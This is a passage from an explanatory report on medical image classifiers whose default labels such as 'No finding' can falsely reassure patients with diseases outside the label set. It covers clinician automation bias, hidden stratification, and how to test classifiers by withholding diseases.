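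Agarwal and colleagues also calculated a threshold for children, choosing the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. It cut false alarms from 134 to about 58, but sensitivity fell to 80%, so the classifier would miss 40 children instead of 25. They describe the new threshold as safer, but as with the Dutch X-rays, that depends on whether a radiologist still reads every film.

All seven conditions were on the software's list, so a child whose only abnormality was a broken rib would have counted as healthy. The software did flag two children with unlisted diseases, but gave both the wrong label. It marked a bone cancer in a rib as a nodule, among other things, and a malformation of blood and lymph vessels as fluid around the lung.

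Other tools have done much worse. Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of software trained on adults and tested on children, and 18 reported weaker performance. One program found 95.5% of lung nodules on adults' CT scans but 53.1% on children's. The children's nodules were half as wide on average. Results were usually worst in the youngest children, and the Freiburg study included none under two. Another study found that software detected only half of collapsed lungs in children aged two and under, and adjusting the threshold for children raised this to 60%.

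In one study in the review, a pneumonia model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 68% in children, and 45% of its negative results were wrong. That share was so high mainly because most of the children tested had pneumonia (about 73%, as the figures imply). In a clinic where 10% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 3% of negative results wrong.

### Moving between hospitals and countries

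Some systems work well on patients who differ from those in their training data. Laborie and colleagues describe a program for thyroid nodules that was trained on adults and did about as well on children in South Korea and the United States. It scored between 0.91 and 0.93 at ranking cancers above harmless nodules. But 41% of the nodules were cancerous in one group of children and 18% in the other, and a ranking score does not reflect that difference. If the program had a sensitivity and specificity of 85% in both groups, 11% of the nodules it labeled "benign" would be cancerous in the first group and 4% in the second.

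CheXzero performed less evenly across patient groups on a collection of chest X-rays from Alicante in Spain. Yang, Liu and their team examined 48 findings that the model recognised reasonably well. For 31 of them, the share of cases it missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. For 45, the share differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some findings had few cases, and some were not diseases, such as a breathing tube in the neck.

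A classifier that treats groups equally where it was developed may not do so elsewhere. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier from Stanford that had wrongly labeled about the same share of ill men and ill women "No finding" there. On the Boston X-rays, it wrongly cleared 39 more women and 8 more men per 1,000 ill patients of each sex than it had at Stanford.

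Disease frequency differs enough between these collections that this difference alone can change a patient's label. Collapsed lungs appear in 8.7% of the Stanford images but 0.3% of those from Alicante. Suppose a classifier built in Alicante gives a patient a 3% probability of a collapsed lung. If the disease looks the same at Stanford, the standard correction for disease frequency raises this to about 50% there. The real shift is harder to calculate, because the hospitals may also differ in whom they X-ray and how they label the images.

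Patients' ages can also differ. Only 103 of Stanford's 223,458 images come from patients under 18, compared with 1,298 of 5,323 in a collection from Hanoi. A classifier trained on Stanford's images would therefore have almost no training data for the many children it would be used on in Hanoi. Testing in poorer countries is especially important for childhood pneumonia, which kills an estimated 700,000 children under five a year in low- and middle-income countries. Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) report in *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence* that most models have never been tested on newly collected patient data from those countries. They collected X-rays in Ibadan, Nigeria, to develop and test their own model.

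## How does a default label harm patients, and when does it help them?

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 10,000 patients. Of these, 500 have the target condition and 200 have a treatable disease that is not on the classifier's list. The classifier misses 5% of the patients with the target condition. It gives the default label to 80% of those with the unlisted disease and to 90% of everyone else.

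| | Patients | Given the default label |
|---|---|---|
| Target condition | 500 | 25 |
| Unlisted treatable disease | 200 | 160 |
| Neither | 9,300 | 8,370 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,555 |

The negative predictive value is 99.7% (8,530 of 8,555), yet 185 of the patients with the default label, or 2.2%, have a treatable disease.

The default label is good evidence against the target condition, which 5% of all the patients have, compared with 0.3% of those given the label. The unlisted disease is almost as common among patients with the label (1.9%) as among all the patients (2.0%). The label therefore gives a doctor good reason to stop worrying about the target condition, but almost no reassurance about other diseases.

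### Being labelled "reflux" and having reflux

The same gap appears when the default label is a harmless diagnosis. In the chest-pain case from Humpherys and Jones, the patient labelled "reflux" had a 5.57% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, compared with 0.1% for someone who really has reflux.

Of 1,000 patients with this result, about 700 would have reflux or muscular pain, and perhaps one of them would die or have a cardiac arrest. The other 300 would have a dangerous cause, and 55 of them would die or have a cardiac arrest. Blocked coronary arteries would account for 27 of these 55 events, torn aortas for 20 and clots in the lung for eight. The program gave a torn aorta a probability of only 4%, but the condition accounts for 20 events because half of the people who have it die or have a cardiac arrest.

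Humpherys and Jones distinguish two errors. One is reporting only a label, which leaves out information about the patient's risk. Suppose a program is 70% sure that each of two patients has a condition with a 1% risk of death. The remaining 30% is for a condition with a 2% risk in one patient and a 90% risk in the other. Both patients get the same label with the same confidence, but their overall risks of death are 1.3% and 27.7%.

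The other error is to attach the wrong risk to the label. Someone looks up the death rate of people who have reflux and applies it to everyone a program has labelled "reflux", including patients whose torn aortas it missed. A hospital can correct this without changing the software by following everyone who gets the label and counting how many come to harm. This gives only an average for the group, so it does not restore the lost information. But it is especially useful for a default label because the count includes harm from diseases that nobody put on the program's list.

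Humpherys and Jones correct the label by multiplying the probability of each condition by its risk and adding up the results, to get 5.57%. This method requires accurate probabilities and a condition called rigidity, which means that the patient's details may change how likely each disease is, but not how dangerous it is once the patient has it. Suppose the patient is young and stable, and each of the three dangerous causes is only a fifth as deadly for her as the table of risks assumes. Her true risk is then about 1.2%. The label's 0.1% is too low by about one percentage point, while the corrected figure is too high by more than four. Humpherys and Jones show that this can happen even when every probability is right. Still, an overestimate like this would usually lead to an unnecessary scan, while an underestimate could do the patient much more harm.

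### What doctors' own default labels miss

In *Pathology is common in subsequent visits after admission for non-specific abdominal pain*, Ravn-Christensen, Qvist and colleagues (2019) followed up 390 patients whom Hvidovre Hospital in Denmark had sent home with the label "non-specific abdominal pain" during three months in 2014. Doctors had given this default label without software. The researchers used national records to find patients who returned to any Danish hospital within three months.

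Sixty-four patients came back with abdominal pain, and 25 of them (6% of the original 390) had a specific diagnosis. Ten had gallstones or another gallbladder or bile duct problem. Four had appendicitis, including two whose appendix had burst. One had a twisted ovary or fallopian tube. Half of the 25 had returned within four days. Nobody died or was found to have cancer.

The 6% is an imperfect estimate of missed disease. It includes a case of constipation and a pregnancy, and some patients may have developed a new problem after going home. But the researchers also left out 155 patients whose doctors had already booked a follow-up visit, and these may well have been the ones the doctors were least sure about.

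The label also covered patients with different risks. Of those who had been vomiting at the first visit, 13% later got a specific diagnosis, compared with 4% of those who had not. The gap was similar between patients with and without a raised white blood cell count (12% and 5%). The hospital had recorded these facts, but every patient got the same label, "non-specific abdominal pain". Humpherys and Jones describe the same loss of information when a program, rather than a doctor, chooses the label.

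### How a label ends the search

A wrong label does no harm if the doctor keeps looking. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making*, studied whether a few words in a patient's notes can make doctors look less. Their patients all had heart failure and came to an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure could explain the breathlessness, but so could a clot in the lung, which is treatable and can kill. The note written on arrival mentioned heart failure for some patients and gave only the symptom for others.

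UCLA Health's *Anchoring bias can delay testing and diagnosis* describes a study of 108,000 American veterans. Doctors were a third less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, when a patient's note mentioned heart failure, according to Respiratory Therapy's *Bias May Affect Testing for Pulmonary Embolism*. Yet over the next 30 days, clots turned up equally often in patients with and without that mention, so it was a poor reason to test less. The study was observational, so the groups may have differed in ways the records do not show.

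*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading finding. The students made more mistakes on these cases, and spent less time on them when the misleading finding came near the beginning. If doctors behave similarly, software that prints "No finding" before the doctor has looked at the image will do more damage than software that prints it afterwards.

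### When the software is wrong

Several research teams have measured how clinicians respond to wrong software output. All three studies in the table include sick patients whom real or simulated software failed to flag.

| Study | Clinicians | Sick patients missed or untreated, without software | With wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, lung cancer on X-rays | 5 radiologists | 3% | 21–33% |
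| Taib and colleagues, breast cancer on mammograms | 10 screening readers | 29% | 61% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, causes of breathlessness | 259 hospital clinicians | 31% | 41% |

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing a default label. The researchers showed five radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer, and told them that an AI program had marked each one "Normal" or "Abnormal". In fact, the researchers had chosen the labels themselves and marked four of the cancers "Normal". Without labels, the radiologists almost always asked for a follow-up scan for these four patients. With the false label, they failed to do so in a fifth to a third of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the result. These figures are rough because each session included only 20 readings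 of the four cancers. But the same radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the labels, so the false label is the most likely explanation for the difference.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied software whose default was to leave an area unmarked. Experienced readers from the British breast screening programme looked at 60 mammograms without software, then again six weeks later with a Lunit product that marks suspicious areas. The product had failed to mark 14 cancers. The researchers tracked the readers' eyes, which paused slightly less often on these images with the software (0.44 fixations per second) than without it (0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the readers searched less when the software had not highlighted the right place.

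Part of the drop may have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would raise the number of missed cancers whatever the software showed. That would also explain why they did better on images where the software had raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of these women instead of 21%. The difference in eye movements is also small compared with the doubling of missed cancers.

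In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and the clinicians chose the treatments. Wrong predictions made the clinicians leave more patients untreated, as the table shows, and treat more patients needlessly (55%, up from 40%).

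A second group of clinicians saw the model's predictions for some conditions, but for those it would have got wrong, they saw a message that the model "defers to you". They had to confirm beforehand that this meant the model was giving no opinion. Needless treatment fell back to 41%, but untreated disease stayed at 42%, about as high as with wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the missing prediction as a "no", or that the conditions with a visible prediction came to mind more easily. A doctor whose patient has an unlisted disease is in a similar position, because the software displays results for other diseases but not for that one.

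That is an inference, because none of these experiments used a disease outside the software's list. Doctors who suspect a disease outside it might discount a "No finding" label, but they would have no reason to if they didn't know what the list covers.

Wrong suggestions also mislead experienced radiologists, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested risk category. The least experienced chose the right category for 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Again the AI was simulated, and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

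Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for those who got error-free advice. Because the trial had no group without ChatGPT, part of that gap may come from the loss of good advice rather than from the errors misleading physicians.

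### Why overall accuracy can improve anyway

Counting every error that clinicians share with software can overstate how often the software misled them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 had switched from a right answer to the wrong one. Across the whole trial, 477 readings went from wrong to right with the AI's help and 32 went from right to wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, also found that AI improved diagnosis overall, although wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%.

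These trials are better evidence about ordinary patients than the experiments in the table, whose designers deliberately included many wrong answers. The lung pathology AI was wrong in about 2% of readings, so it had few chances to mislead anyone. But a classifier cannot name an unlisted disease, and the one in the example at the start of this section gives the default label to 80% of the patients who have it. The same software can therefore help doctors with most patients and repeatedly mislead them about this small group, and the average will still show an improvement.

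### Where the label goes next

Once a label is in the record, other people rely on it. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists accepted a false "Abnormal" label 86% of the time when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file, and 81% of the time when they believed the hospital would delete it. The difference was similar for a false "Normal" label (33% versus 27%), but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that doctors feel safer agreeing with an AI when its result is on record.

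Later doctors may also take an uncertain label as settled. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* reports a patient whose doctors treated suspected nerve inflammation, partly with high-dose steroids, when the more likely explanation was a disorder in how the nervous system functions. The report argues that clinicians trust earlier specialists' work, so a tentative label seems more certain each time it is passed on. This is a single case, and its label was too specific rather than too vague. Doctors could come to accept a vague label in the same way, but it would lead to no treatment.

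Labels can also affect what insurers pay for. Humpherys and Jones extend their chest-pain example to an insurer that pays for a scan when the risk of death or cardiac arrest is at least 2%. The patient qualifies, with a risk of 5.57%. But the request carries a diagnosis code, and if that code is for reflux, an automated rule uses a risk of 0.1% and refuses payment. Sending the probabilities of the coded diagnoses does not help if these are only reflux and muscular pain and the insurer rescales them to add up to 100%. The rescaling leaves out the dangerous causes, just as a classifier leaves out unlisted diseases when it divides by its total.

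The proposed remedy is to report how much probability the list leaves out. If the insurer knows that 30% of the probability belongs to other conditions with risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the patient's overall risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve the scan. A classifier has no such figure for unlisted diseases.

### How many wrong labels lead to a dangerous delay

The British trial of the Leeds program by Adams and colleagues is unusual in counting wrong labels and dangerous delays separately. A bad diagnostic error meant that the first doctor named a condition that did not need surgery, or named nothing, and the patient turned out to need an emergency operation. A bad management error was a decision that delayed a necessary operation by 24 hours or otherwise put the patient's life at risk. Before the program was introduced, bad diagnostic errors affected 6.3% of patients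 and bad management errors affected 0.9%.

There was roughly one dangerous delay for every seven bad diagnoses. Other doctors presumably caught most of the rest in time, because these patients were in hospital, in pain, with surgeons nearby. About one in five patients who suffered a bad management error had a death linked to it, or 0.17% of all patients. Once the program was in use, bad diagnoses fell to 2.7%, dangerous delays to 0.2% and the linked deaths to 0.04%.

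The ratio would be worse in places with fewer people to catch the mistake. Nobody re-examines a patient the next morning if a screening clinic has sent her home with a negative result. It also matters whether the disease causes symptoms. The Danish patients came back within days because they were still in pain. Someone with early glaucoma feels nothing, so a wrong "not suspected" may stand until the next screening visit or until she has lost some of her sight.

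### What a correct default label saves

Most people who get a default label have nothing that needs treatment, and for them the label is useful. Wellwood and colleagues (1992) studied 5,193 patients with abdominal pain and concluded that the main benefit of computer-aided diagnosis was earlier recognition of non-specific pain. Doctors who recognise non-specific pain early can spare the patient a hospital admission, and sometimes an operation.

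Adams and colleagues found that fewer patients with non-specific pain had operations after the program arrived. The share fell from 25% to 10% in hospitals where patients went straight to a surgical ward, and from 9.5% to 5.6% in hospitals where they came through the emergency department. In these operations, surgeons found nothing that needed emergency surgery and usually removed a healthy appendix. Patients with non-specific pain who were admitted also went home sooner, after an average of 3.3 days instead of 4.0.

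The two studies are probably not independent, because the 1992 paper most likely covers the same patients as the eight-centre trial. Wellwood was a surgeon at Whipps Cross Hospital in London and one of the trial's researchers, and the trial included 5,194 patients from Whipps Cross. The trial also showed that part of the benefit came from the paper forms.

Even so, needless operations and missed disease both fell, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst halved, so the doctors were not simply trading one error for the other. If they had only become more willing to write "non-specific", burst appendixes should have become more common. They seem to have become better at telling appendicitis from non-specific pain. A classifier that assigns its default label whenever nothing on its list fits would not bring this benefit.

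Alarming defaults also harm patients. The skin classifiers that labelled nearly half of the unlisted conditions as cancer would have sent many people with scars or eczema for a biopsy. False alarms also sway doctors, though the evidence is mixed. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists asked for a needless scan in 51% of readings without AI and in more than 80% when the AI had wrongly marked the X-ray "Abnormal". False alarms did not mislead the readers in Taib and colleagues' study. Ravn-Christensen and colleagues argued against scanning everyone with abdominal pain, because only 6% of the patients they followed had a missed diagnosis, and scans produce false positives and find conditions that would have gone away untreated.

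### Which default is safer?

Humpherys and Jones use an old rule from medical decision theory that a test is worth doing when the harm it can prevent outweighs its own harms and costs. A test can therefore be worth doing even when the dangerous disease is probably absent. In their chest-pain case, the three serious causes have a combined probability of only 30%, and no sensible doctor would wait for that to reach 50% before testing.

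The rule can be written for a default label. Let *p* be the share of patients with the label who have a treatable disease, *H* the harm that a further test would prevent in each of them, and *C* the harm and cost of the test for someone who did not need it. If the test finds every case, it is worth doing when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the worked example, 185 patients with the default label have a treatable disease and 8,370 do not, or about 45 for each one who does. Testing them all makes sense only if missing the disease is more than 45 times as bad as doing a needless test. Missing a perforated bowel is very likely that much worse than doing a needless quick scan, but missing eczema is clearly not that much worse than doing a needless skin biopsy. For a patient with a rash, a reassuring label with advice to come back if it persists would be safer.

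The negative predictive value is the wrong measure for this question. A hospital that counted only the 25 missed target cases would find about 341 patients without the target condition for each one with it. It would therefore test these patients only if missing a disease were more than 341 times as bad as a needless test. If the true ratio of harms were between 45 and 341, it would wrongly decide not to test them.

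A hospital can also treat patients with the same label differently. Among the patients sent home with "non-specific abdominal pain" in the Danish study, the ratio of those without a specific diagnosis to those with one was about 7 to 1 if they had been vomiting and about 23 to 1 if they had not. If a missed diagnosis is 15 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, scanning would be worthwhile only for the patients who had been vomiting.

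## Which tests on stored cases would reveal the failure?

Whether patients with a default label need another test depends on how many of them have a treatable disease. Developers can study this before any patient is at risk by running the classifier on stored cases, which are old images or records with a known diagnosis. Most already test on stored cases, but they usually choose and score them in ways that leave out the patients who would reveal the problem.

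### Patients who never enter the test

Kazimierczak, Sultani and colleagues (2026), in *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, tested Diagnocat, a program that uses three-dimensional X-ray scans of the head to classify how the jaws and teeth fit together. They screened 150 patients at a private dental practice and kept 59. Their rules excluded anyone with a cleft lip or palate or a syndrome affecting the skull and face. That is reasonable in a study of ordinary orthodontic patients, but these are the people most likely to have a condition outside the program's label set, so the study cannot show whether the program would leave their diagnosis blank or give them an ordinary one. The rule may have made little difference here, since all 91 exclusions were due to scans that covered too small an area (86) or patients who moved (5).

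Sometimes the software itself excludes cases. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a chest X-ray program that judged 11 of 2,568 examinations unsuitable, and they left these out of the analysis. None of the 11 patients had a collapsed lung, the condition being studied, so the program had not rejected any case it was supposed to find. In a test for unlisted diseases, however, the images a program cannot process may be the most informative.

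### How to score a missing answer

Diagnocat often gave no diagnosis. For skeletal class, which describes how far forward the upper jaw sits relative to the lower one, it answered for only three of the 59 patients. All three answers were right, so its accuracy was 100% if blanks are excluded and 5% if they count as failures. Kazimierczak and colleagues counted blanks as failures, because a dentist can do nothing with them, but excluded them when measuring agreement between the program and the orthodontist.

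The results for dental class (how the upper and lower molars meet) could give four different accuracies. The orthodontist could not classify 15 of the patients, mostly because they had no permanent first molars. The program gave no answer for these 15 or for another ten. It named a class for the remaining 34, and the published figures imply that 13 of those answers were correct.

| Way of counting | Correct | Accuracy |
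|---|---|---|
| Only patients for whom the program named a class | 13 of 34 | 38% |
| Only patients whom the orthodontist could classify, with blanks as errors | 13 of 44 | 30% |
| All patients, with every blank as an error | 13 of 59 | 22% |
| All patients, with a blank as correct if the orthodontist also gave no class | 28 of 59 | 47% |

Kazimierczak and colleagues reported the last figure, although they had said they would count blanks as incorrect. The last method is the fairest of the four for scoring a program that leaves a blank when none of its labels fits, but it makes this program look better at naming a class than it was.

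For a patient with an unlisted disease, leaving the diagnosis blank is better than giving any label on the list. If a test counts every blank as an error, developers can raise the score by replacing blanks with a default label, as British doctors could with "non-specific abdominal pain". If a test ignores blanks, a program can score well by answering only easy cases. Developers can avoid both problems by reporting the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers separately for listed and unlisted diseases.

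### Hidden stratification

A test that includes every patient can still miss the failure if it reports only average performance. A classifier can do poorly on a subgroup that the data do not label, while good performance on everyone else keeps the average high. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification and tried three ways of detecting it.

In the first, schema completion, an expert lists the important variants of a disease in advance and labels them in the test images. The researchers did this for a hip fracture detector with a near-perfect ranking score of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of those across the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of subtle ones. It missed subtle fractures, which a tired doctor is most likely to need help with, about five times as often as fractures in general.

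They also used schema completion on a collection of limb X-rays whose only labels were "normal" and "abnormal". A radiologist who re-read the images found that 40% of those with degenerative joint disease had originally been labeled "normal", so a classifier trained on such images would learn to give this disease the default label. This may partly explain why the classifier did much worse on joint disease than on other abnormalities. It did best on images with metal implants, scoring 0.98, even though these made up only 11% of the abnormal images.

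The second method, error auditing, starts from the classifier's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the cases of collapsed lung that a chest X-ray classifier had missed and noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain. He then labelled the drains in the test images and found that the classifier scored much lower on patients without one. Its positive results were also less reliable in these patients. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 90% in patients with a drain.

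The third method uses an algorithm to sort images into groups with similar features, then compares the groups' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the images in the group with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. Anyone comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the drains. The method was much less useful on the limb X-rays, because joint disease made up similar shares of the two groups, 12% and 8%.

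Each method can miss a subgroup. An expert's list omits whatever the expert did not think of, an auditor may overlook a rare pattern, and an algorithm can find a subgroup only if the features it uses distinguish that subgroup from other cases.

Unlisted diseases are harder to find than variants of a listed one. If the test data label a patient with a perforated bowel "No finding", and the classifier gives the same answer, the test counts it as correct and an auditor has no error to examine. A group consisting only of such patients would appear to have perfect accuracy. Radiologists would need to re-read the images labelled "No finding" and record every disease they show, which amounts to schema completion for the default label.

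### A system without the chest-drain gap

Seah and colleagues tested whether Annalise CXR, a program with labels for 124 findings, also did worse on collapsed lungs without a drain. Three chest radiologists read the test X-rays with access to the patients' earlier and later images and any CT reports. Oakden-Rayner was one of the researchers, though Annalise CXR's manufacturer funded the study and employed or hosted most of the others.

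The program performed about as well among patients without a drain as it did across all patients. Its ranking score for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981 across all patients and 0.986 among those without a drain. For a tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe sideways, the scores were 0.997 and 0.998.

The subgroup comparison was easier in one respect because the researchers excluded everyone with a drain, including about 170 patients without a collapsed lung. A program that relied on drains would have raised false alarms on those patients. Still, a program that needed a drain to detect a collapsed lung could hardly have scored 0.986 on patients without drains.

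The result shows that a program can detect collapsed lungs well without depending on chest drains. Seah and colleagues think the long label set helped, because it included drains as a separate finding. The largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who were lying down or half sitting up, the only one of the four subgroups studied that had no label in the training data. But a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. The researchers did not train the same program with fewer labels, so the size or quality of the training data could explain the good performance instead.

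The test X-rays also came from the same sources as the training images, so the gap might reappear at another hospital. The study covers variants of a disease on the program's list, so it does not contradict the earlier finding about the older classifier or show what label Annalise CXR would give a patient with a condition outside the 124 on that list.

### Searching for subgroups that nobody has named

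Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues later improved on the simple grouping algorithm in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They used an algorithm that divided the images into 15 groups based on the classifier's prediction for each image and features from CLIP, a separate general-purpose model trained on pictures and their captions. The algorithm did not need the patients' diagnoses, but the researchers needed them afterwards to calculate each group's accuracy.

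They first checked the method on a problem they had created. They added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and placed each more often on images of enlarged hearts so that the classifier would learn to rely on them. They then treated the lines as known and the tag as hidden. Comparing images with and without the lines missed most of the gap in accuracy that the tag had caused. The grouping algorithm found this gap without information about either mark.

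The classifier had to recognise an enlarged heart on unaltered chest X-rays. It was right about 90% of the time in most groups but less than 60% of the time in the worst. Comparisons by age, sex, ethnicity and other recorded characteristics revealed no group with accuracy that low. The groups where the classifier did poorly did not match any of these characteristics well, so someone would still have to examine the images to find out what they had in common.

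A low accuracy also does not show which kind of mistake the classifier made. In a similar test on skin images, the classifier correctly labelled only 5% of a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers, so it must have called at least 684 of the harmless lesions malignant. To find falsely reassured patients, researchers should rank the groups by the share of ill patients who received a harmless label.

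Olesen and colleagues used a similar method on atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, and noticed cables from heart monitors in the images. Among patients with the disease, the cables appeared in 99% of sampled images from the group the classifier handled best and 50% from the group it handled worst. Among patients without it, they appeared in 10% of the best-handled group's sample and 95% of the worst-handled group's. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the cables as a sign of disease, so it could wrongly report "No finding" for patients without a monitor. The researchers, who are not radiologists, had to check only 100 images from each group instead of labelling the whole collection.

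They also found that, in the same public collection of X-rays, the share of collapsed lungs with a drain differed significantly between their labels and those of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. So the gap in performance may be real, but its exact size depends on who labelled the drains and which images they chose.

### Withholding a disease on purpose

The most direct way to learn what happens to an unlisted disease is to remove a listed one. A developer could do this in five steps:

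1. Choose a treatable disease from the label set, such as a collapsed lung.
2. Remove it from the label set, and remove every image that shows it from the data used for training and for setting thresholds.
3. Retrain the classifier.
4. Run it on test patients who have this disease and no other.
5. Count how many of them get each remaining label, and how many get no answer.

The developer would then restore the disease and repeat the test with another. The fourth step matters because an alarm triggered by a second, listed disease would make the classifier look safer than it is.

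The second step simulates a disease that is absent from the training data. But many unlisted diseases do appear there, under the label "No finding". To simulate these, the developer would keep the images and relabel them "No finding". This may well produce more false reassurance than removing the images, since it trains the classifier to treat the disease as normal. Shi and colleagues withheld six chest conditions from a classifier and found that even keeping the images without any labels for those conditions changed the result.

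Competitions have begun to test models on findings they weren't trained to label. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a task with six findings for which entrants received no training labels: swollen lymph nodes, large air pockets in the lung, an enlarged thyroid, dead tissue caused by a blocked blood supply, thin bones and a curved spine. The organisers took 505 X-rays with at least one of these findings from the main collection and 159 candidates from the National Institutes of Health collection. Three radiologists independently read each candidate. Models must recognise the unseen findings, which is harder than avoiding a false "No finding". The same images could show how often a model with a fixed label set calls these patients normal.

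Developers can withhold only diseases for which they have enough examples, and these may be easier to recognise than the rare diseases that were never on the list. A hospital that buys a finished product cannot retrain it with a disease withheld, so it would have to ask the manufacturer for the results or test the product on unlisted diseases from its own archive.

### Three measures, and how they can disagree

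Researchers usually give each image an unfamiliarity score, such as 100% minus the classifier's top probability, and measure how well the score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The area under the curve (AUC), the ranking score from earlier sections, is here the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

A second measure, false alarms at 95% detection, is the share of familiar images flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This is closer to a practical decision, because each false alarm sends a doctor a patient whom the software could have diagnosed.

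Neither measure depends on which label an undetected patient receives. For that, a developer needs the reassuring share, calculated separately for each withheld disease:

reassuring share = patients with the disease who get a reassuring label and no warning / all test patients with the disease

The developer should decide in advance which labels count as reassuring. "No finding" always does, and so does "mole" for a skin infection.

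In this invented example, a developer tests a chest X-ray classifier on 1,000 patients with three withheld diseases. The developer sets the warning threshold so that 5% of familiar images exceed it.

| Withheld disease | Patients | AUC | Warning that the case is unfamiliar | Labelled "pneumonia" | Labelled "No finding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tumour | 600 | 0.99 | 580 | 15 | 5 |
| Broken rib | 300 | 0.97 | 270 | 0 | 30 |
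| Free gas in the abdomen | 100 | 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| All three | 1,000 | 0.935 | 855 | 15 | 130 |

The overall AUC is the average of the three values, weighted by the number of patients: 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.935. Most readers would consider that a good result, even though the scores for free gas are no different from those for familiar images. As a result, only 5% of patients with free gas get a warning, and the other 95% go home with "No finding" or depend on a doctor to notice the gas.

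The false alarm rate at 95% detection would expose the problem in this example. To catch 950 of the 1,000 patients, the developer would have to catch at least 50 of the 100 with free gas, even after catching everyone else. Because their scores look like those of familiar patients, the developer would also have to flag at least 50% of the familiar patients. But if only 40 of the 1,000 had free gas, the developer could reach 95% without catching any of them, and the false alarm rate could be low. A developer can therefore completely miss a disease that makes up less than 5% of the unfamiliar test cases without affecting this measure much.

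The measures can also disagree in the other direction. A classifier that labels every unfamiliar disease "pneumonia" with high confidence would have a poor AUC and a reassuring share of zero.

### Rare skin diseases as a test

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) built one of the more realistic tests of this kind in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, photographed with ordinary digital cameras. They treated the 26 most common conditions as familiar and divided the other 199 among training, tuning and testing so that no rare condition appeared in more than one set. The final test contained 1,192 patients with common conditions and 937 patients with 65 rare conditions that were absent from the training and tuning data.

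This separation prevents a developer from training a classifier on particular rare diseases and then presenting its recognition of them as an ability to recognise unknown ones. Roy and colleagues point out that it may also make the test harder than real use, where some of the rare diseases from training would reappear. They excluded patients with more than one condition, but real clinics also see such patients.

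Using only the classifier's top probability to detect rare cases gave an AUC of 0.72, and a threshold that caught 95% of them also flagged 81% of common cases. The best combination of models raised the AUC to 0.83 and lowered the false alarm rate to 61% at the same detection rate. It would catch about 890 of the 937 rare cases but also flag about 730 of the 1,192 common ones. A clinic would have to send most of its patients to a dermatologist, including most of those whose condition the classifier was trained to recognize.

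Dermatologists also rated each rare condition by the worst that could happen without treatment. The best system's AUC for recognising conditions as unfamiliar was 0.89 for high-risk conditions, 0.81 for medium-risk ones and 0.83 for low-risk ones. The higher score for high-risk conditions is encouraging, but that group had only 64 cases and included conditions that are rarely dangerous, such as hives.

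Roy and colleagues tried to account for consequences by giving each kind of mistake a penalty. The penalty was one point for any wrong label and half a point for refusing to label a familiar condition. Mistaking a dangerous rare disease for acne therefore carries the same penalty as mistaking it for a cancer, although a cancer label would probably lead to a biopsy and an acne label would not. A higher penalty for falsely reassuring labels would have made the test better reflect what happens to patients.

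### Near and distant unfamiliar cases

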